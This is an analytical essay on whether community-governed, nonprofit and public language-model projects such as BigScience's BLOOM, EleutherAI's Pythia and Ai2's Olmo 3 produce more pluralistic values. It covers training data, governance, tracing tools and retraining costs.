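# Community-governed and nonprofit language models as a route to pluralism

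## What community and nonprofit developers are, and what pluralism asks of them

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict which word comes next, and a chatbot is a language model further trained to answer people. Large companies such as OpenAI, Google, Meta and Alibaba build most of the well-known ones. Others come from volunteer collaborations, nonprofit institutes, universities and public computing centres, and from startups that train models across computers in many places. Many of these builders hope that a different kind of developer will produce models with a wider range of values and viewpoints. That hope depends on whether changing who governs a model changes its answers, which is an empirical question.

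Governance here means who has the right to decide a model's data, training aims, release terms and later changes, and how they decide. A model's value profile is the pattern of its answers to political, cultural and moral questions under stated conditions. It isn't obvious that governance affects this profile, which results from a long series of technical choices. A governing body can change the profile only by influencing those choices.

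### How a chatbot is made, and where values enter

The Olmo models are a convenient example because their developer, Ai2 (the Allen Institute for AI), a nonprofit research institute in Seattle, publishes the whole process of building them. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes that process stage by stage.

Developers start by collecting text, most of it from the public web. Choosing which languages and sites to include, and how many forum posts for each scientific paper, is a value choice about whose writing goes in. The resulting collection can lean politically even if nobody intended it to. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports that about 5.4% of the documents in the pre-training collections it examined engaged with politics, and that across all its datasets left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by about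 three to one on average. The Pile, which the nonprofit EleutherAI put together, had the largest political share, with 4.46% of documents leaning left and 1.75% leaning right, so noncommercial collection evidently doesn't guarantee a different balance.

Next, a program called a quality filter, often a trained classifier, selects the pages that enter the training data. Ai2 drew a training mix of about 6 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from a pool of about 9 trillion tokens of cleaned text, and repeated some of the documents that scored well for quality. Developers make a value choice when they decide what counts as good writing. A filter that favours textbook prose leaves less room for sermons, dialect and forum quarrels, whose writers may hold different opinions from the people who write textbooks.

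Most of the money goes to training the base model, which only predicts text. For the larger Olmo 3 model, this took about 47 days on a cluster that grew to 1,024 Nvidia H100 processors, and everything afterwards took only about nine more. Ettinger and colleagues put the total cost at $2.75 million, assuming two dollars per processor-hour and a training recipe that already works. The value choice at this stage is what the model should be good at, because that determines the mix of data and the tests that guide it. Olmo 3's targets were long-context reasoning, function calling (operating other software), coding, instruction following, general chat and knowledge recall, and did not include a range of viewpoints.

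A base model asked about immigration may respond in the style of a pamphlet, a news report or an angry comment thread. Post-training turns it into an assistant with a more consistent style. The builder first trains it on example answers, then usually on pairs of answers labeled to show which is better, and then often on rewards for good performance. In post-training, the builder makes a value choice about what a good answer to a contested question looks like and who gets to write it.

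*Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that this choice matters. The researchers took base models from Meta's Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 families and trained copies of each on two public sets of example answers, WildChat (real conversations between people and a chatbot) and Alpaca (machine-written tasks and answers). They then asked the models 550 questions on 11 contested topics and had GPT-4o label each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. On immigration, WildChat training raised the smallest Llama model's average probability of a neutral answer by 0.38. Training the same base model on Alpaca changed that probability by only 0.01 and instead raised the probability of a supportive answer by 0.15.

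Preference training afterwards did little to change the models' stances. Bhatia and colleagues attribute this to the standard datasets, where the preferred and rejected answers usually express nearly the same values. When they built a preference dataset with a real contrast in values, the stances did shift. They also suspect that the neutrality in WildChat comes from GPT-3.5, the OpenAI model whose replies it records. If so, a community that trains on WildChat adopts OpenAI's choice about how to handle contested questions, possibly without discussing it.

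The last stage is release, where the value choice is who may use, inspect and alter the model. A closed model stays on its owner's servers. Anyone can download an open-weight model's weights (the numbers it has learned) and train them further. A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and usually checkpoints (copies saved during training). *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) points out that companies blur this line to their own advantage. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, requires the freedom to use, study, modify and share a system for any purpose. Meta called Llama open source while restricting how people could use it. By contrast, according to the European Open Source AI Index's *OLMo* entry, Olmo 3.1 has a permissive licence, published training code, and published data and weights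 for both the base model and the assistant.

### Five kinds of builder

"Community and nonprofit" covers very different organisations. An open collaboration brings together volunteers from many institutions to build one model, as the BigScience workshop did for BLOOM. A nonprofit institute employs its own researchers, and Ai2 is the clearest example. Linåker, Osborne and colleagues interviewed developers from 14 open projects, including these two, about who holds authority (*A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI*, 2025).

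Public institutions are a third kind of developer. The Swiss model Apertus comes from the Swiss AI Initiative, which is led by the federal institutes of technology in Lausanne (EPFL) and Zurich (ETH), according to EPFL's *Apertus* page. The page also credits engineers at CSCS, the national supercomputing centre, with helping to build the model. The initiative has a steering committee, according to hpc-ch's *Apertus* announcement. CSCS (2026) dates the latest version, Apertus 1.5, to 24 July 2026. Most of the funding is public, and Swisscom (2025), a telecommunications company and itself a partner, lists the sources.

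A decentralized network trains one model over the ordinary internet, using computers in many places and often with different owners. Psyche, from the startup Nous Research, is an example. The company says in *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* that it intends to develop its own models on the network. Finally, a fine-tuning community trains an existing model further, which avoids the expensive initial training. The Polish foundation SpeakLeash built its Bielik models on a base from the French company Mistral. SpeakLeash's members gave more than 60,000 responses to surveys on toxic language, while the founders kept control of the critical decisions about training.

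Fortune (2025) reported that Nous raised $50 million in April 2025, almost all of it from the cryptocurrency investor Paradigm. SiliconANGLE's *Nous Research raises $50M for decentralized AI training led by Paradigm* (2025) reported that Nous had raised another $20 million in earlier rounds.

| Kind of builder | Example | Who decides | Who pays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open collaboration | BigScience (BLOOM) | Volunteer working groups; Hugging Face, a company, has the final say | French state (computing time); Hugging Face (staff) | Linåker and colleagues |
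| Nonprofit institute | Ai2 (Olmo) | The institute | Donors and partners | Linåker and colleagues |
| Public institution | Swiss AI Initiative (Apertus) | EPFL and ETH Zurich, which lead the initiative | CSCS (over 10 million processor-hours), the ETH Board, Swisscom and other partners | EPFL; Swisscom |
| Decentralized network | Nous Research (Psyche) | The company, for its own models | Investors | Nous Research; Fortune |
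| Fine-tuning community | SpeakLeash (Bielik) | The founders, on training | Volunteers give labour; Mistral trained the base model | Linåker and colleagues |

Nous Research and Prime Intellect, the two well-known names in decentralized training, are investor-funded companies, not nonprofits. Even when many people own the computers that train a model, one firm may decide what it trains on.

Open weights also don't imply community governance. A Meta developer told Linåker and colleagues that people had downloaded Llama models and their derivatives 650 million times and had uploaded some 60,000 altered versions. None of those people gained a vote on Llama's training data. They could send requests, but Meta could choose whether to respond. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023), in *Democratising AI*, distinguish four meanings of democratising AI: spreading its use, development, profits or governance.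 Downloads spread the use and some of the development. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) is stricter and reserves the word "democratic" for systems that collective decision-making has substantively influenced or controlled. Olmo falls short of that standard because, although it is open, it is the work of one institute. BigScience comes closer, even though Hugging Face kept the final say.

### What pluralism could mean

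Pluralism means that people can find differing reasonable viewpoints, either across models or within one model. Either form can exist without the other. When models differ, a person who finds one chatbot too secular or too American can switch to another. A single chatbot can also offer a range of viewpoints by setting out several positions or taking up whichever one the user asks for.

More developers do not automatically mean more variety between models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to open-ended requests and looked at the 50 most similar answers to each request. If every model had its own way of answering, those 50 would all come from one model, but on average they came from about eight. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) dispute how much this proves. They argue that much of the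 measured similarity occurs whenever anyone answers the same prompt, and that better prompting reliably increases variety. Some effect remains under their stricter comparison, and they leave open whether the hivemind is real.

Most researchers describe pluralism within a single model using three definitions from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024). *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) applies all three to an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets.

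An Overton-pluralistic model gives all the reasonable answers to a question. The name comes from the Overton window, political scientists' term for the range of opinions a public finds acceptable. Formally, each question *x* has a set *W(x)* of answers that are supported by suggestive but inconclusive evidence, or that a significant part of the population would accept. A model *M* is Overton-pluralistic if *M(x) = W(x)*. On the streets question, it would set out the case for broad expansion, for expansion with exemptions and for leaving things as they are. Somebody has to decide which answers belong in *W(x)*, and including too many gives fringe claims false balance.

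Steerable pluralism is a model's ability to answer faithfully from a requested perspective, which may be a value, a school of thought or the outlook of a group. For example, if a user asks the model to put access for people with limited mobility first, it should reason from that priority throughout. A model can change its answer without representing the perspective faithfully, as when it responds to "answer as a farmer" with a stereotype of farmers.

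Distributional pluralism means matching how often people give each answer. For a model *M* and a population *G*, *P<sub>M</sub>(y | x) ≈ P<sub>G</sub>(y | x)* should hold for every answer *y* to a prompt *x*. If residents split 50%, 30% and 20% over the three street policies, the model's answers should split the same way over many runs. This suits simulated surveys better than advice, and it reproduces harmful opinions in proportion to their popularity. Averages can also hide errors about particular groups. In a hypothetical example from Wu and Bodhwani, 80% of one group and 20% of an equally large group favour a policy, and a model that swaps the two figures still gets the overall figure of 50% right.

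Early evidence suggested that post-training damages this third kind. Sorensen and colleagues compared base models with their assistant versions on international survey questions. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from American respondents' answers was 0.36 for the base model and 0.52 for the assistant version, where 0 is a perfect match. Those models are now several generations old, so the result does not describe current systems.

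Each definition leaves a decision that a governing body could make: which answers are reasonable, which perspectives users may request, or which population to match. This is the best reason to think governance might matter. But the definitions also complicate the hope for variety between models. If two developers agreed on the set of reasonable answers, *W(x)*, and both achieved perfect Overton pluralism, their models would give the same answers. A model that matched Polish opinion would differ from one that matched Swiss opinion, but that difference wouldn't make either model more steerable.

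### Two tests

The first test is whether a community or nonprofit model expresses different values from commercial models by default. Researchers ask all the models the same questions under the same conditions, with no instruction about viewpoint, and compare the values in their answers. A difference counts only if it is larger than the one produced by rewording a question. Even then, governance is only one possible cause, because the models usually also differ in size, age and language mix.

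The second test is whether people outside the developer can shift the model's value profile, through instructions or further training, without harming its abilities, and what materials and money they need to do so. A closed chatbot with an unusual outlook could pass the first test but largely fail this one, while a bland open-weight model could do the reverse. Community and nonprofit models face a demanding comparison here, because Bhatia and colleagues moved the stances of Meta's and Alibaba's models with no loss on standard benchmarks. Passing the second test therefore doesn't require a noncommercial developer. A fully open model also lets people intervene earlier, in the data or partway through training.

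There are four competing views of how well community and nonprofit models should serve pluralism. The first is that broad participation in making a model, as at BigScience, changes the model's values. The second is that openness is what matters, because published data, code and checkpoints let other people study and alter a model whatever its defaults. The third is that decentralized training will end a few companies' control over computing power, so that more people decide what models learn. The fourth, a sceptical view, is that noncommercial developers' models end up with much the same values as mainstream ones, because their developers mostly use the same filtered web text, standard transformer design and post-training methods.

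## BigScience and the view that participation changes a model's values

BigScience was a volunteer research workshop that built BLOOM, a language model with 176 billion parameters, in 2021 and 2022. It is the main test case for the view that broad participation changes a model's values, because its members agreed on a set of values in writing and tried to build the model to match them. They also published enough detail for outsiders to trace one of those values from the founding document to the training data and beyond.

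### The case for participation

In *BLOOM*, BigScience participants Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022) compare technical design to regulation because both shape people's lives, and they object that developers don't openly consult the people affected. They argue that when a few companies judge a model by their own measures of performance, those companies put their own values ahead of the users'.

A block list meant to filter pornography out of training data also removed LGBTQ+ text and text in African American English. Another project treated links from Reddit as a sign of quality, and models trained on the resulting data favored American views. Someone from an affected group might have caught either mistake before training.

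Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues (2022) add in *BigScience* that people with poor internet access leave little text on the web, so a developer who uses whatever text is there will leave them out. A collaboration can look for the missing text. People who know a language and its region can pick better sources, notice when a filter removes ordinary writing, and object while changes are still possible. The finished model should then serve more people than one built by a single firm that consults people only after training.

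This is a convincing account of how omissions happen. It is less convincing on whether repairing them changes a model's answers to moral and political questions, since adding text in twenty more languages can fail to add any new opinions.

### How the workshop ran

The idea for BigScience came out of talks in late 2020 and early 2021 between Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and staff of GENCI and IDRIS, the French public bodies behind the Jean Zay supercomputer. Wolf and other organisers co-wrote the account by Akiki and colleagues, so it is an insiders' history, though a fairly candid one. The organisers applied for a large public grant of computing time and named openness, inclusion and responsibility as the project's values. The final training run took about three and a half months and nearly 1.1 million processor-hours.

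Members worked in groups, each with chairs who organised its part of the project. The number of groups grew from the ten first proposed to 30, covering data, model design, engineering, evaluation, law and ethics. Anyone could join several groups or start a new one.

Groups were supposed to decide by consensus, going ahead only after they had dealt with the concerns of everyone who was directly affected or had relevant expertise. Members discussed proposals in shared documents and chat channels so that people in any time zone could comment. The chairs held calls every two weeks and alerted other groups to decisions that concerned them. Members settled many technical questions on GitHub, a site for sharing and reviewing code.

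The supercomputer's schedule limited how far this could go. The training text had to be ready by a fixed date, so groups worked at the same time on tasks that should have been done in sequence. Ideally, for example, members would have agreed on rules for governing data before anyone looked for sources. Hugging Face often supplied the resources needed to make decisions and meet deadlines, including two employees who managed the programme. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the workshop would have achieved as much without that help.

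BigScience also never became a legal entity. This made it easier for many people with jobs in industry to join without much oversight from their employers, but it meant the project couldn't pay contributors or buy licences for text. Participation therefore favoured people who could afford to work for nothing, or whose employers let them.

### The ethical charter

BigScience's ethical charter describes a bottom-up process. Organisers tried to collect the opinions of all participants, and then experts in applied ethics and law made a final revision. The aim was consensus, and any member who disagreed with a value had the right to object "at appropriate times and places". The charter contains no procedure for settling objections.

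Drafting it was difficult. According to Akiki and colleagues, discussions of what each value meant became emotional, and getting many people involved took considerable effort. Engagement rose once there was a first draft to argue about. The organisers adopted the final version through a questionnaire, which reached members who had no time for ethical debate but left less room for nuance.

The charter starts from value pluralism, the idea that people may rank moral values differently without any of those values being less important. To hold together a group whose members rank values differently, its drafters borrowed the Confucian idea of harmony, in which different parties coexist without becoming the same. They separated intrinsic values, which are worth having for their own sake, from extrinsic values, which are means that the project could replace. Inclusivity, diversity, openness, reproducibility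 and responsibility are intrinsic. Working across disciplines is a means to inclusivity, and building a multilingual system is a means to diversity.

These values all concern how researchers should work and who should benefit, not what a model should tell someone who asks about abortion or immigration. The charter could therefore affect BLOOM's value profile only indirectly, through the choices members made in its name. Diversity is the easiest value to trace because BigScience gave it a concrete goal of covering the world's 20 most spoken languages at once, and perhaps hundreds later with the help of native speakers.

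### From the charter to the training text

The training collection, ROOTS (Responsible Open-science Open-collaboration Text Sources), holds 1.6 terabytes of text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

The organisers began with eight of the world's largest languages and recruited fluent speakers of each. On the advice of language communities, they then widened Swahili to the Niger-Congo family, and Hindi and Urdu to the Indic languages. Any three fluent participants could later add a language if they promised to choose its sources and guide its processing. This condition made sense because projects that rely on software to recognise languages, with no speakers to check, often collect mislabelled or worthless text.

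Grassroots research groups, including Masakhane, which works on African languages, then helped run hackathons where participants added data sources to a shared catalogue. This produced 252 sources, with at least 21 for each language category. *The BigScience ROOTS Corpus* (Laurençon, Saulnier and colleagues, 2023) reports that members also proposed 456 websites to widen the data's geographic range.

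Many of the nominated websites never reached the model. Together with home pages from the catalogue, they came to 614 web domains. The team took copies of the sites from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. It found no match for 48 domains and no usable pages for another 27, which left 539. After the team removed duplicates, cleaned the text and dropped every domain with less than two megabytes left, 147 datasets remained. Some of the losses were harmless. Wikipedia, for example, was already in the collection in another form. But two megabytes is over 300,000 words of English, a threshold that a national broadcaster passes far more easily than a village newspaper.

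Community-selected sources made up 62% of ROOTS by size. This figure slightly overstates the community's influence because it includes program code, which makes up about 11% of the collection. The team took the list of programming languages from AlphaCode, a code-writing system built by Google's DeepMind. Human-language text from community-selected sources was therefore only about half of ROOTS.

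The remaining 38% came from OSCAR, a ready-made extract of Common Crawl. Laurençon and colleagues give two reasons for using it. Earlier models had relied on this kind of web text, so leaving it out would have made comparisons unreliable. The project was also about a third short of the text it needed to make the best use of its computing time.

Members still had some control over the OSCAR text. Native speakers set the filters for 13 languages, using a tool that showed the effect of each threshold. The filters removed 48.8% of the Bengali documents and only 5.2% of the Basque ones. BigScience intended them to keep anything that humans had written for humans, whatever its content, because it wanted accountable people to judge content when they chose sources. But nobody had chosen OSCAR's sources, so the largest single block of text went in without that judgement.

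### What the language mix looked like

The table uses the sizes that Le Scao and colleagues report, with shares calculated from them.

| Part of ROOTS | Gigabytes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| English | 485.0 | 30.1% |
| Simplified Chinese | 261.0 | 16.2% |
| French | 208.2 | 12.9% |
| Spanish | 175.1 | 10.9% |
| Program code | 174.7 | 10.8% |
| Arabic | 74.9 | 4.6% |
| Hindi | 24.6 | 1.5% |
| 22 African languages together | 0.43 | 0.03% |

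Participation clearly changed which languages were included, but it had much less effect on how much text each one contributed. Without volunteers, a project like this would hardly have included Fon, Wolof or Kikuyu. African languages make up nearly half of the 46 languages but supply only about one part in 3,700 of the text, and more than half of that is Swahili. Chitumbuka, a language of Malawi and Zambia, has 170 kilobytes, roughly the length of a novella, which is too little for a model to learn much about how its speakers see the world.

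The mix also did not follow the number of speakers. Hindi has more speakers than French but received less than an eighth as much text. The true gap is probably larger, because counting bytes exaggerates the amount of text in non-Latin scripts, as *BLOOM* (2024), the journal version of the paper, points out. France supplied the founding researchers, the computer and a large archive of scientific articles, which may help explain why French received so much text.

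Russian, German and Japanese are missing, although standard counts place all three among the 20 most spoken languages, which the charter aimed to cover. A shortage of speakers can't be the whole explanation, because Akiki and colleagues list Russia, Germany and Japan among the countries where contributors lived. The sign-up rule required speakers who were willing to take responsibility for a language, so coverage depended on who volunteered.

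### A plan for continuing control over data

BigScience also wanted the people behind the text to keep some control over it after collection. *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology* (Jernite, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) sets out a system for this. A data provider, such as a newspaper or an archive, would license its text to a data host, preferably one in a similar legal and social setting. The host would let model builders use the text under a contract that passed on the provider's conditions and banned further copying. Anyone who found private information about themselves in the text could ask the host to delete it, and model builders might have to fetch a fresh copy at set intervals so that deletions took effect. A stewardship organisation would bring these parties together with lawyers and advocates for affected groups.

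The workshop didn't have time to set up this organisation before training began. Instead, it took smaller steps, such as asking for permission where it could, as with the French newspaper *Le Monde*. It also kept each source separate for as long as possible so that members could respect that source's conditions. The project could directly redistribute 223 of the 498 datasets in ROOTS. Even the full system would have governed datasets and not finished models, because deleting a document from a host doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

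### BLOOM and BLOOMZ

The commitment to many languages did affect one technical component of BLOOM, the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens. OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's OPT both reused a tokenizer made for English, which tends to split words in other languages into many small fragments. BigScience trained its own tokenizer on the ROOTS mix and compared it with single-language tokenizers, aiming for it to be no more than 10 percentage points worse. It used fewer tokens per word than the French tokenizer (1.17 against 1.30) but missed the target for Arabic (1.34 against 1.16).

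The designers made other decisions based on performance. They tested designs on smaller models, scored them on standard language tasks and chose the same general type of transformer as GPT-3.

BigScience released BLOOM under a Responsible AI Licence, which its legal and ethical working group developed to account for later uses of the model. The licence is another way of putting the charter into practice, but it governs people's conduct and can forbid harmful uses of BLOOM without changing any of the model's answers.

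To make BLOOM better at following instructions, BigScience trained it further on a collection of tasks called xP3, producing BLOOMZ. Members helped prepare this material at a series of hackathons, where they wrote more than 2,000 prompts for over 170 English datasets. Each prompt turns a dataset entry into an instruction, for example by taking a film review and asking whether the reviewer liked the film. The project then extended the collection, and xP3 covers 83 datasets, 46 languages and 16 types of task, in roughly the same language proportions as ROOTS. The instructions were in English, but BigScience also produced a separate version with machine-translated instructions.

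The BigScience community influenced how the tasks were worded and which languages they covered. The answers mostly came from datasets that other researchers had made for tasks such as translation, summarising and answering factual questions. These tasks give a model little guidance on moral disagreement, and BigScience doesn't describe any process in which members decided what counts as a good answer to a contested question.

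This is the weakest link between the charter and the model's values. In Bhatia and colleagues' experiments, it was the example answers that moved the models' stances. At the equivalent stage, BigScience could consult hundreds of people from many countries, but it had them write task instructions. The workshop's organised work ended in May 2022, six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The choice was understandable, because researchers at the time thought of this kind of training mainly as a way to improve performance on tasks, but it means BigScience never tested the most direct way for participants to affect a model's values.

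### Who took part and who held influence

More than 1,200 people registered, and the organisers could trace contributions to the released work from 365 of them. Those whose location they knew lived in 38 countries, with the largest group in the United States. When Akiki and colleagues surveyed participants at the end, only 24 replied, mostly people with a background in computer science. Respondents liked the project's openness but criticised the dominance of English and the poor communication between groups. Most wanted more top-down direction, a chance to join earlier and more funding. With so few replies, the survey is better evidence of what problems could arise than of how common they were.

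*Towards Openness Beyond Open Access* (2023) follows how people joined, contributed to and came to lead three open collaborations: BigScience, The Turing Way, which develops tools and ways of working, and a Mozilla Festival group on trustworthy AI. The researchers, two of whom had helped to organise BigScience, interviewed community leaders. Their study helps explain how a newcomer can become an organiser, but it can't explain why most people who registered left no traceable contribution.

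Akiki and colleagues describe a bottom-up project that worked by consensus, but Hugging Face probably had more influence than any other participant. It employed the programme managers, supplied resources to get decisions made on time, and ran the chat system where most of the discussion happened. The follow-up project, BigCode, builds models for writing code and made company leadership explicit. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow lead it jointly, while technical governance takes place in working groups and task forces.

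One objection is that BigScience replaced one narrow group with another. A Kenyan computer scientist and a French one may differ less in outlook than either does from a farmer in their own country. Jernite and colleagues partly accept this, acknowledging that their participants represented only a small portion of the world's social and cultural settings. In response, they based their data-governance values partly on international human rights agreements, which have a much wider reach than any workshop. They also added two principles because scholars dispute how universal those agreements are. The first is that local knowledge takes precedence in local decisions, and the second is that the values can change in response to the people they affect.

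Akiki and colleagues defend how BigScience recruited participants. Organisers approached grassroots groups, advocacy organisations, national libraries and universities before the goals were fixed, and they looked for people from varied backgrounds to serve as chairs. They also supported research that did not contribute to BLOOM, so that participants from poorer regions could pursue their own aims instead of just supplying data.

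Some evidence suggests that the makeup of the group mattered. Participants with ties to Africa and South-East Asia warned that fully open data could invite exploitation and pressed for a fair distribution of the benefits, points that a narrower group might well have missed. The data-governance proposal accordingly includes a right to "just rewards" for individuals and communities whose language others use.

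The reply is still incomplete, because involving a wider range of researchers gives no authority to the many more people who only use a model or appear in its data. In the proposed system, advocates would have represented those people inside the stewardship organisation, which did not yet exist when BLOOM was trained.

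## EleutherAI, Ai2 and the view that openness is what matters

On the second view, pluralism can come from the models that other people make with a nonprofit's published data, code and checkpoints. EleutherAI and Ai2 are the main examples of nonprofits that take this approach. They don't need to agree on values and build them into their models, as BigScience tried to do.

### EleutherAI

EleutherAI began in July 2020 as a group of volunteers who wanted to make a public counterpart to GPT-3, which OpenAI kept on its own servers. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), who were members themselves, report in *EleutherAI* that most of the early participants were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields. They wanted anyone to be able to use and study such a model, and they wanted people outside companies to be able to examine it because they worried that its dangers would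 otherwise stay hidden. Neither aim required the model to have a particular outlook.

The group released GPT-Neo, with up to 2.7 billion parameters, then GPT-J with 6 billion, and GPT-NeoX with 20 billion in February 2022. Each was the largest public English model of its type when it came out. Members also assembled the Pile and wrote a language model testing program that many other groups adopted.

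EleutherAI worked on the chat service Discord, where anyone could join and read almost every discussion, and it had no formal membership. Someone with an idea ran a few experiments, recruited volunteers and, once the plan was clear, requested time on the group's shared processors, which sponsors had donated. Phang and colleagues don't describe a founding charter or any votes. A member who disliked a project could ignore it and start another. BigScience, by contrast, agreed on values first, tried to reach consensus, and held its discussions in an invitation-only chat. Many EleutherAI members cared about the risks of AI and weighed them before major releases, but the group didn't need a common position on what a model should say.

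EleutherAI's volunteers often lost interest or delivered work late, and full-time jobs elsewhere limited what they could do. In early 2023 EleutherAI became a nonprofit institute. Its *The View from 30,000 Feet* names three leaders, Stella Biderman, Curtis Huebner and Shivanshu Purohit, and a board of directors to guide them. Donations and grants funded the institute, and The Decoder's *EleutherAI went from Discord coders to a truly open AI research organization* lists the AI companies Stability AI and Hugging Face among the funders. The institute planned to put more effort into studying models, including how they learn and how they produce answers internally.

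### Pythia and the pronoun experiment

EleutherAI designed Pythia, a set of 16 models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters, for this kind of study. Half were trained on the Pile and half on a copy without near-duplicates, and within each half every model saw the same text in the same order. In *Pythia*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) published 154 checkpoints for each model, compared with the eight they counted for BLOOM. They also published a tool that recreates the exact sequence of training text. A researcher can therefore go back to a known point in training, change the text that follows and see what difference it makes.

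Biderman and colleagues did this with gendered pronouns. They took four of the models at a checkpoint with 7% of training left and repeated that last part on the same text, but with masculine pronouns changed to feminine ones. They then tested which pronouns the models linked to which occupations. At every size, the retrained model preferred the stereotyped pronoun less often than the original. The largest, with 6.9 billion parameters, went from favouring the stereotype to favouring its opposite. Scores on a general language test hardly changed.

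This is good evidence that changing the data late in training can change a base model's social assumptions. But pronouns are unusually easy to change because a program can find and replace them. There is no similar way to give a body of text a more religious or less American outlook.

Pythia was built for research, and a research baseline is most useful when it resembles other models, so Biderman and colleagues stayed close to common practice. They largely followed GPT-3's design, and they trained only on English, partly because they didn't feel qualified to judge multilingual text. BigScience could hardly have trained only on English under its charter.

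### What Ai2 publishes with Olmo 3

Ai2 applies the same idea to a modern assistant. Ettinger and colleagues publish the full sequence of stages, data and checkpoints, which they call the "model flow".

Ai2 first pretrains the model on general text, then midtrains it on 100 billion tokens chosen mainly to improve mathematics, coding and question answering. A shorter stage then teaches the model to handle long documents. Post-training produces several versions, including Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. Ai2 releases checkpoints from every stage, the training text, the larger pools it selected that text from, and the code for preparing data, training and testing. People with less computing power can experiment on smaller samples of 150 billion or 10 billion tokens.

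Access to training data lets researchers settle questions they can't settle from weights alone. For example, some studies found that meaningless rewards improved the mathematical performance of Alibaba's Qwen models about as much as correct ones. One suspicion is that the test problems were already in Qwen's training text, but outsiders can't search it to find out. They can search Olmo's, and Ai2 released a version of Olmo 3 for such experiments after removing overlaps between its reward data and the earlier training text. The same applies to values. If a Qwen model leans one way on immigration, nobody outside Alibaba can count the relevant documents in its training text.

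### Tracing an unwanted answer

OlmoTrace is a search tool that compares a model's answer with the text the model was trained on (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025). It first finds the stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training data, keeping the longest match at each point without running past the end of a sentence. The search is fast because Ai2 has already indexed the data alphabetically, so looking up a phrase is like looking up a word in a dictionary.

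Most matches are commonplace phrases of no interest. The program therefore gives each stretch *s* a score by multiplying together how frequent its tokens are in the training data:

*P(s) = p(t<sub>1</sub>) × p(t<sub>2</sub>) × … × p(t<sub>n</sub>)*

Long stretches with rare words get the lowest scores. The program keeps the lowest-scoring stretches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer, and shows up to ten documents for each, with the most relevant first. Checking an average answer against 3.2 billion documents took about four and a half seconds.

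The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* describes a case where this helped. A model misstated its knowledge cutoff, the date after which it has no training data, and OlmoTrace found the false claim in the examples used for post-training. Someone could fix this by correcting those examples and repeating post-training from the published base model, without changing the web text.

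An unwanted political answer would usually be harder to trace. Suppose a model always calls rent control a failed policy. If the phrase comes from a few example answers, the remedy is the same. If it appears on thousands of web pages, the user would have to add other material in midtraining, or remove pages and start again from pretraining. There may also be no match, because a model can pick up an opinion from many texts that each word it differently.

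*Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows how badly rewording affects OlmoTrace, at least for program code. After the researchers renamed variables, OlmoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it fell 30 to 45 percentage points behind a competing method on a measure of how highly each ranked the true source. The researchers were developing a rival tool, but their explanation is convincing, since every changed word breaks an exact match.

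An OlmoTrace match also doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, as Liu and colleagues warn. Yet Ai2 claimed in its November 2025 announcement of Olmo 3 that OlmoTrace lets people see "not only what the model is doing, but why". Finding out why requires changing the training data, retraining the model and comparing the results, as Biderman and colleagues did with pronouns. OlmoTrace is better seen as a way to find documents to test like this.

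### Openness as research infrastructure

At its release in December 2025, Olmo 3.1 Think was close to Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B on Ai2's own tests. It scored higher on a mathematics contest (78.1 against 70.9) and lower on coding (83.3 against 90.2). In June 2026 Nathan Lambert, who had worked on Olmo's post-training, described Ai2's models as obviously far from the frontier, even for their size. He was leaving the institute, and in *Farewell Ai2*, a post in his newsletter Interconnects, he tried to explain why the work had been influential anyway.

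He answers that Ai2's best work is research infrastructure. Published recipes let many researchers ask specific questions about training, far more than Ai2 could answer itself. He recalls visiting a leading university where many graduate students said they were building on Olmo.

That is an anecdote from someone who helped make the models, but people outside Ai2 have reached similar conclusions. In *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, Wolfe also values the models for their transparency rather than their performance. Stoltz and colleagues advise social scientists to start with small, open models, because other researchers can replicate a finding only if they can reproduce the task the model carried out. Ai2's *Tracing knowledge cutoffs* (2025) describes how a team at Johns Hopkins University used Olmo to show that a model's stated knowledge cutoff often differs from its actual one. Purohit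 went further and told The NonProfit Times that EleutherAI's good publicity had made it easier for researchers at other labs to persuade executives to release their work, which is plausible but hard to check.

These are mostly benefits to research. They give the public a wider range of viewpoints only if someone uses the findings to build a model that people want to use. Lambert thinks that fully open recipes for post-training are as far behind as they have ever been, and falling further behind. That is especially bad for pluralism because post-training can change a model's stances so much.

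### Who can afford to change the model

Anyone can download Olmo 3 for free, but altering it takes processor time. The costs in the table are the times Ettinger and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter model, multiplied by their price of two dollars per processor-hour.

| Stage repeated | Processor time | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 9.5 days on 512 processors, then 35 days on 1,024 | $1.95 million |
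| Midtraining | 1.5 days on 1,024 | $74,000 |
| Long documents | 1 day on 1,024 | $49,000 |
| Example answers, one run | 36 hours on 256 | $18,000 |
| Extra reward training for Olmo 3.1 Think | 21 days on 224 | $226,000 |

Changing an early stage also means repeating the later ones. Starting again from midtraining would take about 11.5 days on Ai2's cluster and cost about $565,000, if post-training took as long as it did for Ai2. The 7-billion-parameter version is much cheaper to train. At the training speed Ettinger and colleagues report, midtraining it once would cost about $7,000 and pretraining it about $430,000. None of these figures includes salaries, failed attempts or the work of finding and writing new text.

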